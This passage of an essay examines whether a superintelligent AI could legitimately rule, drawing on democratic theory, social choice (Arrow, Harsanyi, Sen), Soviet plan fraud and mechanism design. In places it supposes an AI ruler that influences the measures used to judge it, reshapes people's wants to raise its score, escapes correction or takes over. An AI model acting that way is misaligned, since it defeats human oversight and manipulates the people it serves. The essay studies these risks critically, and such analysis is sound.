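Karl Popper's defence holds up better. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that we should ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed, instead of asking who should rule. He also favoured small reforms, because people can see what a small reform has done and reverse it. Suppose an elected government gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong, and voters reverse each mistake after 4 years. A ruler that nobody can remove gets only 1 in 100 wrong, but that mistake lasts 50 years. If every mistake does the same harm each year, the elected government does 40 years' worth of harm and the ruler does 50.

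People who couldn't design a dam can still tell when their cellars have flooded, so Popper's argument doesn't require voters to be wise or their errors to be independent. A superintelligence would probably notice most of its factual mistakes sooner than an election would reveal them. But if its goals were wrong, it would judge the results by those same goals and see nothing to correct, so people would still need a way to remove it.

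### Knowing best and having the right to rule

Plato wanted a trained class of philosophers, the guardians, to govern because they would know what was good for the city. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) breaks this kind of argument into three claims: political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know them should rule. The political scientist Robert Dahl disputed the claim about the elite. According to Rost, he thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could have in practice, and that no identifiable group had shown the necessary competence. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, though people could still doubt its virtue. Democrats would then need an argument that holds even if the ruler knows best.

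In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what should be done, but asks, "what makes you boss?" A neighbour may be right that you should exercise more, but that doesn't entitle him to make you do it. Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the *expert/boss fallacy*. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argues that being right doesn't entitle economists to rule, because reasonable citizens could doubt that economists know best. In his view, expertise justifies political power only if reasonable people in general could accept the claim to expertise.

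The economist Bryan Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test came close to assuming democracy from the start. Caplan has a point, since a majority also makes the minority obey. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, face the same problem in asking who should choose an AI's values. They think the most promising objection to leaving the choice to experts is that it may coerce people illegitimately. But this objection favours democracy only if a democratic decision can justify the coercion and an expert decision can't.

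A superintelligence with a long enough record might pass part of Estlund's test. Doubting its arithmetic or weather forecasts could become as unreasonable as doubting a calculator, but people could still reasonably doubt its aims.

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends *epistocracy*, or rule by the competent, without saying that experts deserve power. The blog post *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his reply to Estlund and reports his view that epistocracy is at least less unjust than letting everyone vote. Brennan compares voters to jurors. A defendant could complain that jurors who ignored the evidence had no right to decide his fate, and Brennan thinks citizens can make the same complaint about ignorant or irrational voters. This argument excludes people who fall below a minimum standard. A juror doesn't become unfit to serve because someone wiser exists, so a superintelligence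 wouldn't by itself disqualify voters who met the standard.

In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan discusses a common objection to his own position. In American surveys, white people, rich people, people with jobs and men tend to know more about politics than black people, poor people, the unemployed and women. Giving more power to those who score well would therefore favour groups that already have advantages. Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, argue more generally that choosing voters by observed competence will often bias the selection. Landa and Pevnick (2019) think we don't have to choose between democracy and epistocracy, because a well-functioning representative democracy already produces a form of rule by the competent without provoking the same objections.

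An AI ruler changes this argument because it needs no voters, so nobody has to select them. Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to AI rule, and offers a new objection, which is that under any epistocracy a people would lack adequate opportunity to build a record of moral achievement together. On this view, citizens who campaign and vote to abolish slavery achieve something they would not achieve if an AI abolished it for them. But enslaved people would have good reason to prefer whichever way ended slavery sooner.

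### Kind masters and useful authorities

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that you are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with you at will. He calls this freedom *non-domination*. A slave whose kind master never gives him an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Suppose the city council bans the joiner from sawing at night. He can vote, protest or go to court. An AI ruler might let him saw whenever he liked, but if it could close his workshop without anyone being able to object, he would be less free in Pettit's sense than he is under the council.

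Pettit objects to domination, not to the quality of decisions, so a wiser ruler would not answer his objection. Rost concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate people who had no effective way to contest its actions. A hungry person might still accept domination in exchange for food, and a definition of freedom doesn't establish how much freedom is worth.

Joseph Raz's *service conception* of authority is more open to an AI ruler. Placani (2021) explains its two main conditions in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The first is that you are likely to act better on the reasons you already have if you follow the authority than if you judge for yourself. The second is that acting on those reasons matters more than making your own decision. An AI that set the dose of a child's medicine could meet both conditions, but one that chose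 people's spouses might meet only the first.

These conditions don't require you to elect the authority or follow its reasoning. If a foreign city's AI gave better orders than your own city's AI, it might have authority over you. Some critics think this shows that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, considers whether consent or membership of a community could create one. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, defends Raz's view that expertise can justify authority, but thinks people must still be accountable to one another because nobody has robust enough expertise on many complex political questions. A superintelligence might have robust enough expertise on those questions.

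Raz also requires that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, argues that you must usually be quite a bit more reliable at identifying the expert than at judging the questions yourself. This seems too strict. Suppose you judge correctly 70% of the time, a real expert 95% and a false one 40%. You gain by deferring even if you pick the real expert only 55% of the time.

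Viehoff's other point, which is harder to answer, is that you can judge someone's moral decisions only by your own moral views, whereas you can tell whether a shoemaker is good by wearing the shoes. People with different values will therefore trust different experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all. An AI might earn authority over medicine doses, where everyone can see who recovers, but still have none over whether the city should train nurses or bus drivers.

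### Six tests for a superintelligent authority

Rost imagines an AI authority with a limited job, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty. Elected governments keep every power they haven't delegated, can suspend or dissolve the authority, and must renew its mandate periodically. Rost assumes the AI at least tries to do its job, then applies six tests.

| Test | Question | Human institution used for comparison | Result for a superintelligence |
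|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself and face penalties? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
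| Non-domination | Can people contest its power? | European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it leave alone what lower levels can do? | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can other institutions cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

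Rost calls a failure structural if it comes from the gap in ability and would affect any version of the arrangement. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit more crimes, although its developer kept its workings secret. People could have understood the program if the company had published its workings, so this failure of the legitimacy test wasn't structural. But a superintelligence might reason in ways that no human could follow even with full access. Nobody has a theory of what it would mean to justify a decision to citizens who couldn't understand the justification.

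Non-domination needs new theory for a similar reason. When an official has too much power, people can replace the official or limit the position's formal powers. If the AI's power comes from being far more capable than everyone else, changing its formal powers may not reduce how powerful it is.

The two failures that better design might fix are more familiar. First, an authority that performs well tends to grow, because legislatures give it more work, people forgive it for exceeding its powers in a crisis, and problems rarely fall within a single mandate. Precise limits enforced by independent reviewers could slow this growth. Second, relying on one AI means a single fault could do enormous damage, which several AIs checking one another might prevent.

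Rost's most interesting finding is that the tests stop being independent when applied to a superintelligence. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. If overseers can't tell whether a superintelligence is doing well, several safeguards fail at once, because the overseers can't assess its explanations, decide when to punish it or know what to contest.

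### Must rulers and ruled think alike?

Rost traces these failures to an assumption political theorists rarely state, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Government may not require this, since people already live with institutions that no individual fully understands. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, give the example of a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding its role in the wider economy.

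Citizens need a way to check the ruler's results by means the ruler doesn't control. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could have invented linear programming, but anyone can add up the labour and plywood in the furniture factory's plan and confirm that the factory has enough of both. Likewise, a ruler might discover a policy by reasoning nobody can follow, and then give reasons for it that people can assess.

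That won't work for every decision. If an AI raises taxes to prevent a depression and no depression comes, nobody can observe what would have happened without the increase. Rost adds that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it. Citizens could rely on other AIs to help them assess it, as legislators rely on economists to help them assess a central bank, but they would then have to decide whether to trust those AIs. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) warns that deference would become blind if nobody felt qualified to resist a superintelligent judgment.

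Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the ruler well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so the part of Rost's conclusion that says safeguards fail under a radical gap is true almost by definition. The definition doesn't settle whether a superintelligence with a narrow job would create such a gap, and the answer may be different for delivering bread than for preventing depressions.

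Rost also answers the objection that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a superintelligent ruler. Existing institutions get mixed results, which Rost takes as evidence that the tests aren't rigged. But this shows only that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, not that any superintelligence could pass them.

### Civilisation as the superintelligence

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann (2017) take up Popper's objection to asking who should rule. They think people who try to design a perfectly benevolent AI are still looking for a perfect dictator, and that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence. They borrow a thought experiment in which you pass problems and rewards through a window into a sealed box. A box of algae and fish can turn light into chemical energy and do little else. A box containing an intelligent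 person can solve many more problems, and one containing an industrial civilisation can solve vastly more.

On this view, civilisation has no single goal, but it tends, through voluntary deals, to make some people better off without making others worse off, because people usually agree to a deal only if they expect to gain from it. Peterson and colleagues want AIs to join this system as many separate participants that serve different people, with none able to dominate. They argue that if designers could control one AI well enough to give it the right goal, the designers should use that control to stop any AI from taking over. Their model is the United States Constitution, whose framers divided power mainly to avoid tyranny and accepted that government would be slower as a result.

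Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, also argues that pursuing a singleton could start a war. If one country believes another is about to build an AI that could take over the world, it has a reason to attack first, even if such an AI is impossible.

Evans and colleagues also expect intelligence to remain social. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of thinking together, such as language and writing. They found that AI models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, work through hard problems by simulating a debate between several perspectives, and that this accounts for the models' greater accuracy. In government, the researchers propose having AIs with different values check one another. For example, a labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software, while a court's AI examines the government's risk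 assessments.

The finding about DeepSeek-R1 only weakly supports dividing power, because the debate takes place inside one system. If a single AI can debate with itself, a single ruler could have some of the benefits that Landemore expects from a diverse public. The better reason for separate AIs is that one can object when another abuses its power.

### Whom voluntary cooperation leaves out

Voluntary exchange protects people who can refuse a deal and have something to offer. Peterson and colleagues admire the American Constitution for keeping most of its integrity for 150 years, but for more than seventy of those years it restrained tyranny over citizens while permitting the enslavement of millions of other people.

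Animals can't refuse a deal either. *Welcome New Players* attributes human atrocities against animals to the lack of arrangements for voluntary dealings between species. To a hen, human civilisation is already a superintelligence that doesn't share her interests. The chapter expresses the hope that people, unlike hens, can set up boundaries with AIs in advance.

People may also run out of things to sell. Peterson and colleagues concede that civilisation serves people only while they can offer skills or capital, and that advanced AI may leave human skills with little or no economic value. *Welcome New Players* replies that even someone who is worse at everything can gain by specialising and trading. That is true, but it sets no lower limit on wages. If a machine can do an hour of your work for one cent, nobody has a reason to pay you more than a cent for it.

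Peterson and colleagues therefore suggest an "Inheritance Day", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Everyone alive on a certain day would receive an equal, tradeable share of the unclaimed resources in space. Most of each share would stay in trust at first, so that people didn't lose everything through early mistakes. Anyone born later would depend on what others chose to pass on. A share in an asteroid would also be worthless unless someone stopped the strongest AI from taking the asteroid. *Welcome New Players* admits that voluntary cooperation could break down if one participant grew nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

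Democracy gives people influence even if they have nothing to trade. A woman with no money and no skills she can sell has no say in what bakeries bake, but in an election her vote counts as much as the bakery owner's. She could vote for a tax to buy her bread and, if it passed, it would feed her for as long as those with power accepted the result.

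## Whether a society has one goal to optimise

To optimise a society, a ruler needs a ranking of outcomes. Lange ranked plans by national income, but people in the city might care more about clean air or short working days. The AI's designers could give it their own ranking, but it might then pick an outcome that everyone in the city thinks is worse than another available one. To avoid that, the AI would have to build its ranking from what people want.

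### Majorities that go in a circle

Suppose the city can afford a clinic, a tram line or a park, and asks three voters.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Clinic | Tram | Park |
| Ben | Tram | Park | Clinic |
| Carla | Park | Clinic | Tram |

Three voters, Anna, Ben and Carla, each rank a clinic, a tram and a park. Anna and Carla prefer the clinic to the tram, and Anna and Ben prefer the tram to the park. If the majority's preferences were consistent, a majority would also prefer the clinic to the park, but Ben and Carla prefer the park. The majority's preferences go in a circle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Condorcet described this problem in 1785, and economists call it a *Condorcet cycle*.

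Whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. If the city first votes between the clinic and the tram, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. If it starts with the tram and the park, the tram wins and then loses to the clinic.

On some questions, majority voting doesn't produce cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of three bears choosing how hot to make their porridge. If the options lie along a line, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, an odd number of voters will always produce a consistent majority ranking, with the middle voter's favourite first.

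Majority rule works much worse for sharing things out. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, points out that it tends to be thoroughly inconsistent when people care only about their own shares. No matter how three people divide a cake, two of them can vote to take the third person's slice and split it. The loser can then offer one of the winners a better deal. A planner would often face this kind of problem, because much of its work is deciding who gets what.

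### Arrow's theorem

The AI might look for a better way to combine people's rankings than majority voting. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that every such method has to give up something. He set five conditions:

- The method works whatever rankings people have.
- It produces a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the method ranks it higher.
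- The order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least two people and three options, no method meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second.

The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. Suppose the city adds a swimming pool to the list and gives each option four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. One voter ranks the clinic first, then the tram, the park and the pool. Two others put the tram first and the clinic second. The tram wins by 11 points to 10. If the first voter then moves the tram to last place, the tram drops to 9 points and the clinic wins, although no voter has changed which of the two she prefers. Arrow's condition forbids this reversal. But the first voter may now dislike the tram more than before, and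 it isn't obvious that the city should ignore that.

Arrow's theorem is a result in logic, so more computing power or better surveillance can't overcome it. Even an observing ruler that knew everyone's ranking could not turn those rankings alone into a social ranking that met all five conditions. But the theorem doesn't cover a ruler that uses information beyond the rankings. Anna's ranking, for example, shows that she prefers the clinic to the tram, but not whether she needs the clinic to stay alive or just wants a shorter walk.

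Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds if the ruler knows how strongly each person prefers one option to another but cannot compare one person's gains or losses with another's. If it can compare them, several methods satisfy all of Arrow's conditions.

### Adding up everyone's gains

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's gains in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). He measured preferences by the risks people would accept. Suppose a hospital would be the best outcome for Anna and a car park the worst. If she is indifferent between a school for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of the hospital and a 60% chance of the car park, the school scores 0.4 on her scale, where the car park is 0 and the hospital is 1.

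Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles consistently in this way, that the ruler does too, and that the ruler is indifferent between two options whenever everyone else is. In the form given by Mongin (1994), the ruler's score for an outcome must then be

u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u₁ is the first person's score, a₁ is the weight the ruler gives to that person, and b is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

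*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains why the scores have to add up. Suppose a ruler can use either of two coin tosses to hand out treats. In the first, heads gives Anna and Ben a treat each and tails gives them nothing. In the second, heads gives a treat only to Anna and tails gives one only to Ben. Each of them has a 50% chance of a treat either way, so if they care only about their own treats, neither minds which toss the ruler uses, and the ruler must be indifferent too. If giving out no treats scores zero, the score for giving both a treat must therefore equal the score for giving one to Anna alone plus the score for giving one to Ben alone.

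The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Suppose the hospital scores 1 for Anna and 0.2 for Ben, while the school scores 0.4 for Anna and 0.7 for Ben. With equal weights, the hospital wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If Ben's weight is 1.5 times Anna's, the school wins by 1.45 to 1.3. To set the weights, the ruler has to judge how much the difference between best and worst matters to Ben compared with Anna.

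Many economists once thought that comparisons of well-being between people had no scientific basis. Sen quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". Even with brain scanners, a superintelligence would have to decide which measurements count as a gain. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that the same change in hormones or nerve activity might affect well-being differently in different circumstances.

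Sen thinks rough comparisons are often enough. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even though we can't measure anyone's feelings exactly. In the example, the hospital is the better choice whenever Ben's weight is less than 1.2 times Anna's. If everyone agrees that the right ratio is between 0.9 and 1.1, the ruler doesn't need to know it more precisely.

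The ruler also has to decide how much inequality matters. Suppose one policy gives Anna and Ben 5 units of well-being each, and another gives Anna 10 and Ben none. Total well-being is the same under both. But the scores in Harsanyi's formula come from attitudes to risk and needn't be proportional to well-being. If each person's score is the square root of their well-being, the even split has the higher total score, about 4.5 against 3.2. Sen therefore objected that the theorem doesn't by itself show that a ruler should maximise total well-being.

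Another objection concerns fairness. If one kidney could save either Anna or Ben, and the formula scores the two outcomes equally, it gives no reason to toss a coin rather than give the kidney to Anna. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a toss would give Ben a fair chance.

### Efficiency against private choice

Another conflict remains even when people's gains can be compared. Sen (1970) illustrated it in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with two readers, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

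Suppose each man's own preference should decide whether he reads the book. Lewd would rather read it than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. Prude would rather have nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it, and the ranking again goes in a circle.

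This is a problem for an AI ruler that promises both freedom and Pareto efficiency. If it lets the men choose for themselves, Lewd reads the book, although both would prefer Prude to read it. To get the outcome they both prefer, the AI would have to take the book from Lewd and make Prude read it. The men are in much the same position as the fish farmers on Alexander's lake, whose separate choices left all of them worse off.

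Like the farmers, Lewd and Prude could make a contract. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) discusses one under which Prude alone reads the book. This outcome seems efficient, and both men consent to it. But once Prude has the book, he would rather put it down, and Lewd would rather buy another copy. An AI that enforced the contract would have to monitor what both men read at home, and people disagree about whether that would still be liberal.

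Other critics, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, think Sen misdescribed rights. On their view, a right to choose your own books lets you make the choice but doesn't determine how society should rank the results. Sen agrees that control over the choice matters, but he thinks it also matters whether people get what they want in their private lives, and that the conflict with efficiency remains. A ruler who accepted the critics' account would respect freedom by leaving people to choose what they read, but would have to accept that people will sometimes end up with an outcome they all like less than another.

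The ruler could instead ignore meddlesome wishes, such as Prude's wish about what Lewd reads, but it would then need to decide which wishes are meddlesome. A neighbour who wants the joiner to stop sawing at midnight has a fair complaint about noise, and one who simply dislikes joiners doesn't, but some cases will be harder to judge.

### Conflicting values and changing wants

People also disagree about what makes an outcome good, even when their own interests aren't at stake. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty and equality conflict and have no common measure, so no society could realise all of them fully. If he was right, two well-informed and reasonable people could rank the same two cities differently without either making a mistake.

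The conflict can arise within one mind. Suppose an official compares three housing plans by cost, speed and comfort, and prefers whichever plan does better on two of the three. If these three values rank the plans the way Anna, Ben and Carla ranked the clinic, the tram and the park, her preferences will go in a circle. The mathematician Kenneth May used this idea in 1954 to explain why people in experiments often had circular preferences. But the philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to moral values, because a moral value can rank a given set of options in only one way, whereas a voting method has to cope with the many combinations of rankings that people could have. A ruler might therefore be able to balance its values consistently, but people could reasonably balance them differently.

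Another difficulty is that people's wants depend partly on how they live. The economist Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other economic institutions shape people's tastes and values. If a city builds trams, people will move near the stops and want more trams, whereas if it builds motorways, they will buy cars and want more roads. Either policy could become popular with the people whose lives it had shaped, so their later approval wouldn't show which was better.

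People can also get used to hardship. Sen found that in 1944, after the Bengal famine, widows hardly ever reported being in indifferent health, while widowers often complained of it. People in the Indian states with the worst health care and schools also tended to report the least illness, while people in Kerala, where both were good, reported the most. A ruler that relied on complaints would have sent doctors to the wrong places.

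A ruler could even raise its score by changing what people want. Suppose each person in the city has ten wants and the AI satisfies six of them. It could raise its score from 60% to 80% by satisfying two more, or to 100% by persuading everyone to give up the four unmet wants. To rule that out, the AI would need a standard for judging changes in people's wants, and it couldn't get one just by measuring how satisfied people were afterwards.

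### Goals a ruler could use

The ruler's best compromise may be to calculate the results under several reasonable sets of weights and several views about inequality, and act where they agree. If a vaccine saves thousands of lives at little cost, for example, providing it will be the better choice under almost any of them. This method would give the ruler only a partial ranking of outcomes, but that could be enough to settle many decisions. The ruler could leave the remaining questions to a vote.

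The ruler could also correct wishes that rest on mistakes, as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is meant to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes two men who both want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. A ruler that knew the real odds would have a good reason to disregard their unanimous preference. But people's wishes could still conflict after being corrected. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies Harsanyi's result to CEV, but the AI would still need weights for different people's corrected wishes.

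A more modest goal is to prevent severe harm. The ruler could set a minimum standard of living and prefer whichever outcome leaves fewer people below it. This requires agreeing on where the minimum lies for each person, but not comparing how much different people gain. People may also agree more easily on this goal. Sen noted that voters can be nearly unanimous when they are outraged, for example by a government's failure to prevent a famine.

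A ruler who only tries to reduce the number of people below the line can still harm those furthest below it. Suppose the minimum is 2,000 calories a day, and three people get 1,900, 1,900 and 1,000. If the ruler takes 200 calories from the hungriest person and gives 100 to each of the others, the number below the minimum falls from three to one, but the hungriest person is closer to starving. Sen argued that a measure of poverty should also count how far below the line people are. That would prevent this result, but the ruler would again have to compare one person's hunger with another's. And once everyone was above the minimum, the city couldn't use the goal to decide whether to train nurses or bus drivers.

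### How markets and elections manage

Elections have the same difficulty in combining preferences. Suppose 34% of voters rank the clinic first, the tram second and the park third. Another 33% rank the tram first, the park second and the clinic third, and the remaining 33% rank the park first, the tram second and the clinic third. If everyone votes only for their favourite, the clinic wins, although 66% would prefer either of the others. The tram wins if voters compare the options two at a time, because it beats both the clinic and the park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reports that no single method seems best in all situations. The political scientist William Riker went further and took Arrow's theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea.

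Markets don't produce a social ranking either. A market could reach many different Pareto efficient outcomes, and which one it reaches depends partly on what people owned at the start. Anyone who claims this outcome is best for society has to compare people's gains, as a planner would. In a free market, Sen's two readers can also end up with an outcome they both dislike. Advertisers also shape what people want.

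But markets and elections can work without a complete ranking. A baker and a customer can agree on the price of a loaf without knowing whether the sale leads to the best possible city. An election has to choose a government for a few years, and Popper's defence of democracy requires only that voters can remove it. The economist James Buchanan criticised Arrow in 1954 for expecting a society to choose as consistently as a person. If voters choose the clinic this year and the park at the next election, they may simply have changed governments. However, the city will waste money if it keeps abandoning half-finished buildings.

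An AI ruler could likewise set general rules and let people trade and vote within them. A rule about sawing at night would still favour either the joiner or his neighbours, but the AI could choose a rule without ranking every possible city.

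## Whether people would tell the ruler the truth

Even an AI with a settled goal would depend on people for much of what it needed to know. Samothrakis assumes that the people who report to his planner have an interest in cooperating, but Soviet factory managers often had an interest in hiding the truth.

### What Soviet managers reported

In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2009) used once-secret court and party records to study how managers lied about their output. A factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point typically lost a bonus worth 20% to 50% of his basic salary. Supplies often failed to arrive, and planners could raise a target without warning, so some directors kept secret reserves. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with machines the planners didn't know it had. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan left some of its fields out of its reports, which made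 its yields look higher.

Managers also had a reason not to do too well. As the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect* explains, planners based each year's target on how far the factory had exceeded the previous target. Suppose a factory can make 120 units in a good year and 110 in a bad one, and its target is 100. The manager gets 50 for meeting the target and 1 for each extra unit. If he makes 120 this year, he earns 70, but his target rises to 120 and he will miss it in every bad year. If good and bad years are equally likely, earning the extra 20 this year costs him an average of 25 in every later year. He does better to make 100 and hide the fact that the factory can make more.

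Some officials met their targets with things nobody could use, as often happens when people are rewarded for reaching a number. At the end of 1960, leaders in the city of Cheliabinsk accepted as finished 36 blocks of flats that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some of the blocks had no roofs. The city's executive had shared out a million-rouble bonus for its building work the year before.

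Others reported output that did not exist. In 1959, the Riazan region announced that it had produced 150,000 tons of meat, about three times its annual plan. In *Scandal in Riazan*, Gorlizki (2013) puts the true figure at 60,000 tons and says the scheme left the region's collective farms almost 350 million roubles in debt. Officials had counted the same meat more than once as it passed between regions, and counted future deliveries as already made.

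It is hard to say how common large frauds were. Harrison found 88 cases between 1943 and 1962 that party investigators in Moscow considered proven. Where the records allow a comparison, the fraud averaged 22% of the plan, and it averaged 25% in a separate set of trials from 1946 and 1947. But somebody had reported these cases, and officials may have picked out the worst. Soviet emigrants had told earlier researchers that small lies were everywhere but big ones were rare.

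Most of these lies would have been easy to expose. A factory's managers knew whether the steel they had paid for had arrived, but they might keep quiet because they needed the supplier's goodwill. Local party leaders kept quiet because their own careers depended on the same figures. In August 1943, a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its plan, but it didn't do so until the middle of September. It then fell behind on September's plan, and the provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly. The factory won third prize in a national competition, and the deception probably came out because the workers knew they hadn't earned the prize.

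Gorlizki's comparison of Riazan with a similar region, Kirov, also suggests that collusion mattered. Kirov's leader put his subordinates under much the same pressure to produce meat, but deception there stayed modest. The officials in Kirov had weaker personal ties and were less willing to lie for one another.

Ministries also hid information from the planners. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) reports that ministries often proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning agency, while quietly setting tougher ones for their own factories. To give Gosplan less reason to lie, Stalin made it responsible for telling him the truth but not for economic results. An AI ruler could similarly make sure that the people who measure output aren't rewarded for raising it. But Gosplan still relied on the ministries for information, and in 1933 it complained that their plans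 were too incomplete to use.

### Making honesty pay

Soviet planners could have used better rules. The economist Leonid Hurwicz began the general study of such rules, called *mechanism design*, in 1960. A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report or do into an outcome and payments. Sealed-bid auctions and elections are both mechanisms. Hurwicz called a mechanism *incentive compatible* if each participant does best by reporting truthfully.

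According to the *revelation principle*, any outcome that people's self-interested choices produce under one mechanism can also be produced by an incentive-compatible one, in which honesty is each person's best choice. Suppose every manager does best by understating his capacity by a fifth. The planner could promise to reduce each report by a fifth before setting targets. A manager who honestly reports 120 would then get the target he would have got by claiming 96. He has no reason to lie, because that was already the best target he could get by lying.

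A planner can, in principle, give people any incentives that a market gives them. If no system in which people report honestly can reach some outcome, no market, negotiation or other system can reach it either.

But the manager has to believe the promise. Once he reports 120, the planner knows about the hidden capacity and will be tempted to use it. Stalin refused to bind himself to such promises. Gregory and Harrison report that superiors could change a factory's plan at almost any time, and that searches of the ministries' archives had found only one final annual plan. A superintelligence might keep its promises more reliably, but managers would need some way to check that it would, and some remedy if it didn't.

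The revelation principle also assumes that people work out their best strategies. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, shows that the principle fails when people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do. A ruler that understood their mistakes might therefore do better than the standard theory allows, although people with their own AI advisers would make fewer mistakes.

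### Paying for a footbridge

Suppose a footbridge would cost 900 and only Anna, Ben and Carla would use it. It is worth 500 to Anna, 300 to Ben and 200 to Carla, so the city should build it. If the city divides the cost in proportion to what each says the bridge is worth, Carla will pay 180 if she is honest. If she claims it is worth only 100 to her, the city will still build it and she will pay 100.

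Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a way around this in the early 1970s, building on an idea of William Vickrey's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes the simplest version. If the reported values add up to more than the cost, the city builds the bridge, and each person pays the cost minus the total the *others* reported.

| Person | Value of the bridge | Payment | Gain |
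|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 500 | 900 − 500 = 400 | 100 |
| Ben | 300 | 900 − 700 = 200 | 100 |
| Carla | 200 | 900 − 800 = 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |

Carla does best by telling the truth, whatever Anna and Ben report. She can't lower her payment by lying, because it depends only on their reports. Her own report affects only whether the city builds the bridge. If she claims the bridge is worth 50 to her, the total drops to 850, the city doesn't build it, and she loses her gain of 100. If it really were worth only 50 to her and she claimed 200, she would pay 100 for something worth 50.

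But the three of them pay only 700 for a bridge that costs 900. If the city divides the missing 200 equally among them, Carla could save money by lying. She would owe about 167 in total if she told the truth. If she claimed that the bridge was worth only 110 to her, the shortfall would shrink to 20 and her total to about 107. The city could cover the shortfall from general taxes instead, but then people who never use the bridge would pay for part of it.

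The scheme is also vulnerable to the kind of collusion that kept Soviet frauds going. If Anna and Ben agree to each add 100 to their reports, each pays 100 less. Carla's payment falls to minus 100, so the city pays her to accept the bridge and ends up 600 short.

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed how to balance the budget if participants know how likely the others are to have each value. Honesty then gives each person the best result on average, though not in every case. But some people expect to lose by taking part, so the scheme works only if it is compulsory.

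A ruler can compel people, which gives it an advantage over voluntary bargaining. If a project needs everyone's agreement, the chance of funding it can fall towards zero as the group grows, even when everyone knows it could make them all better off. The Academy thinks this may help explain why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, which required unanimity for such projects. Krier's bargaining agents would face the same difficulty whenever a deal needed everybody's consent.

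### Elections and pianos

Payments like Carla's work when being richer or poorer doesn't change what the bridge is worth to people. Without payments, the ruler can do much less. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order, the only voting rules under which nobody can ever gain by lying are those that always choose the same person's favourite.

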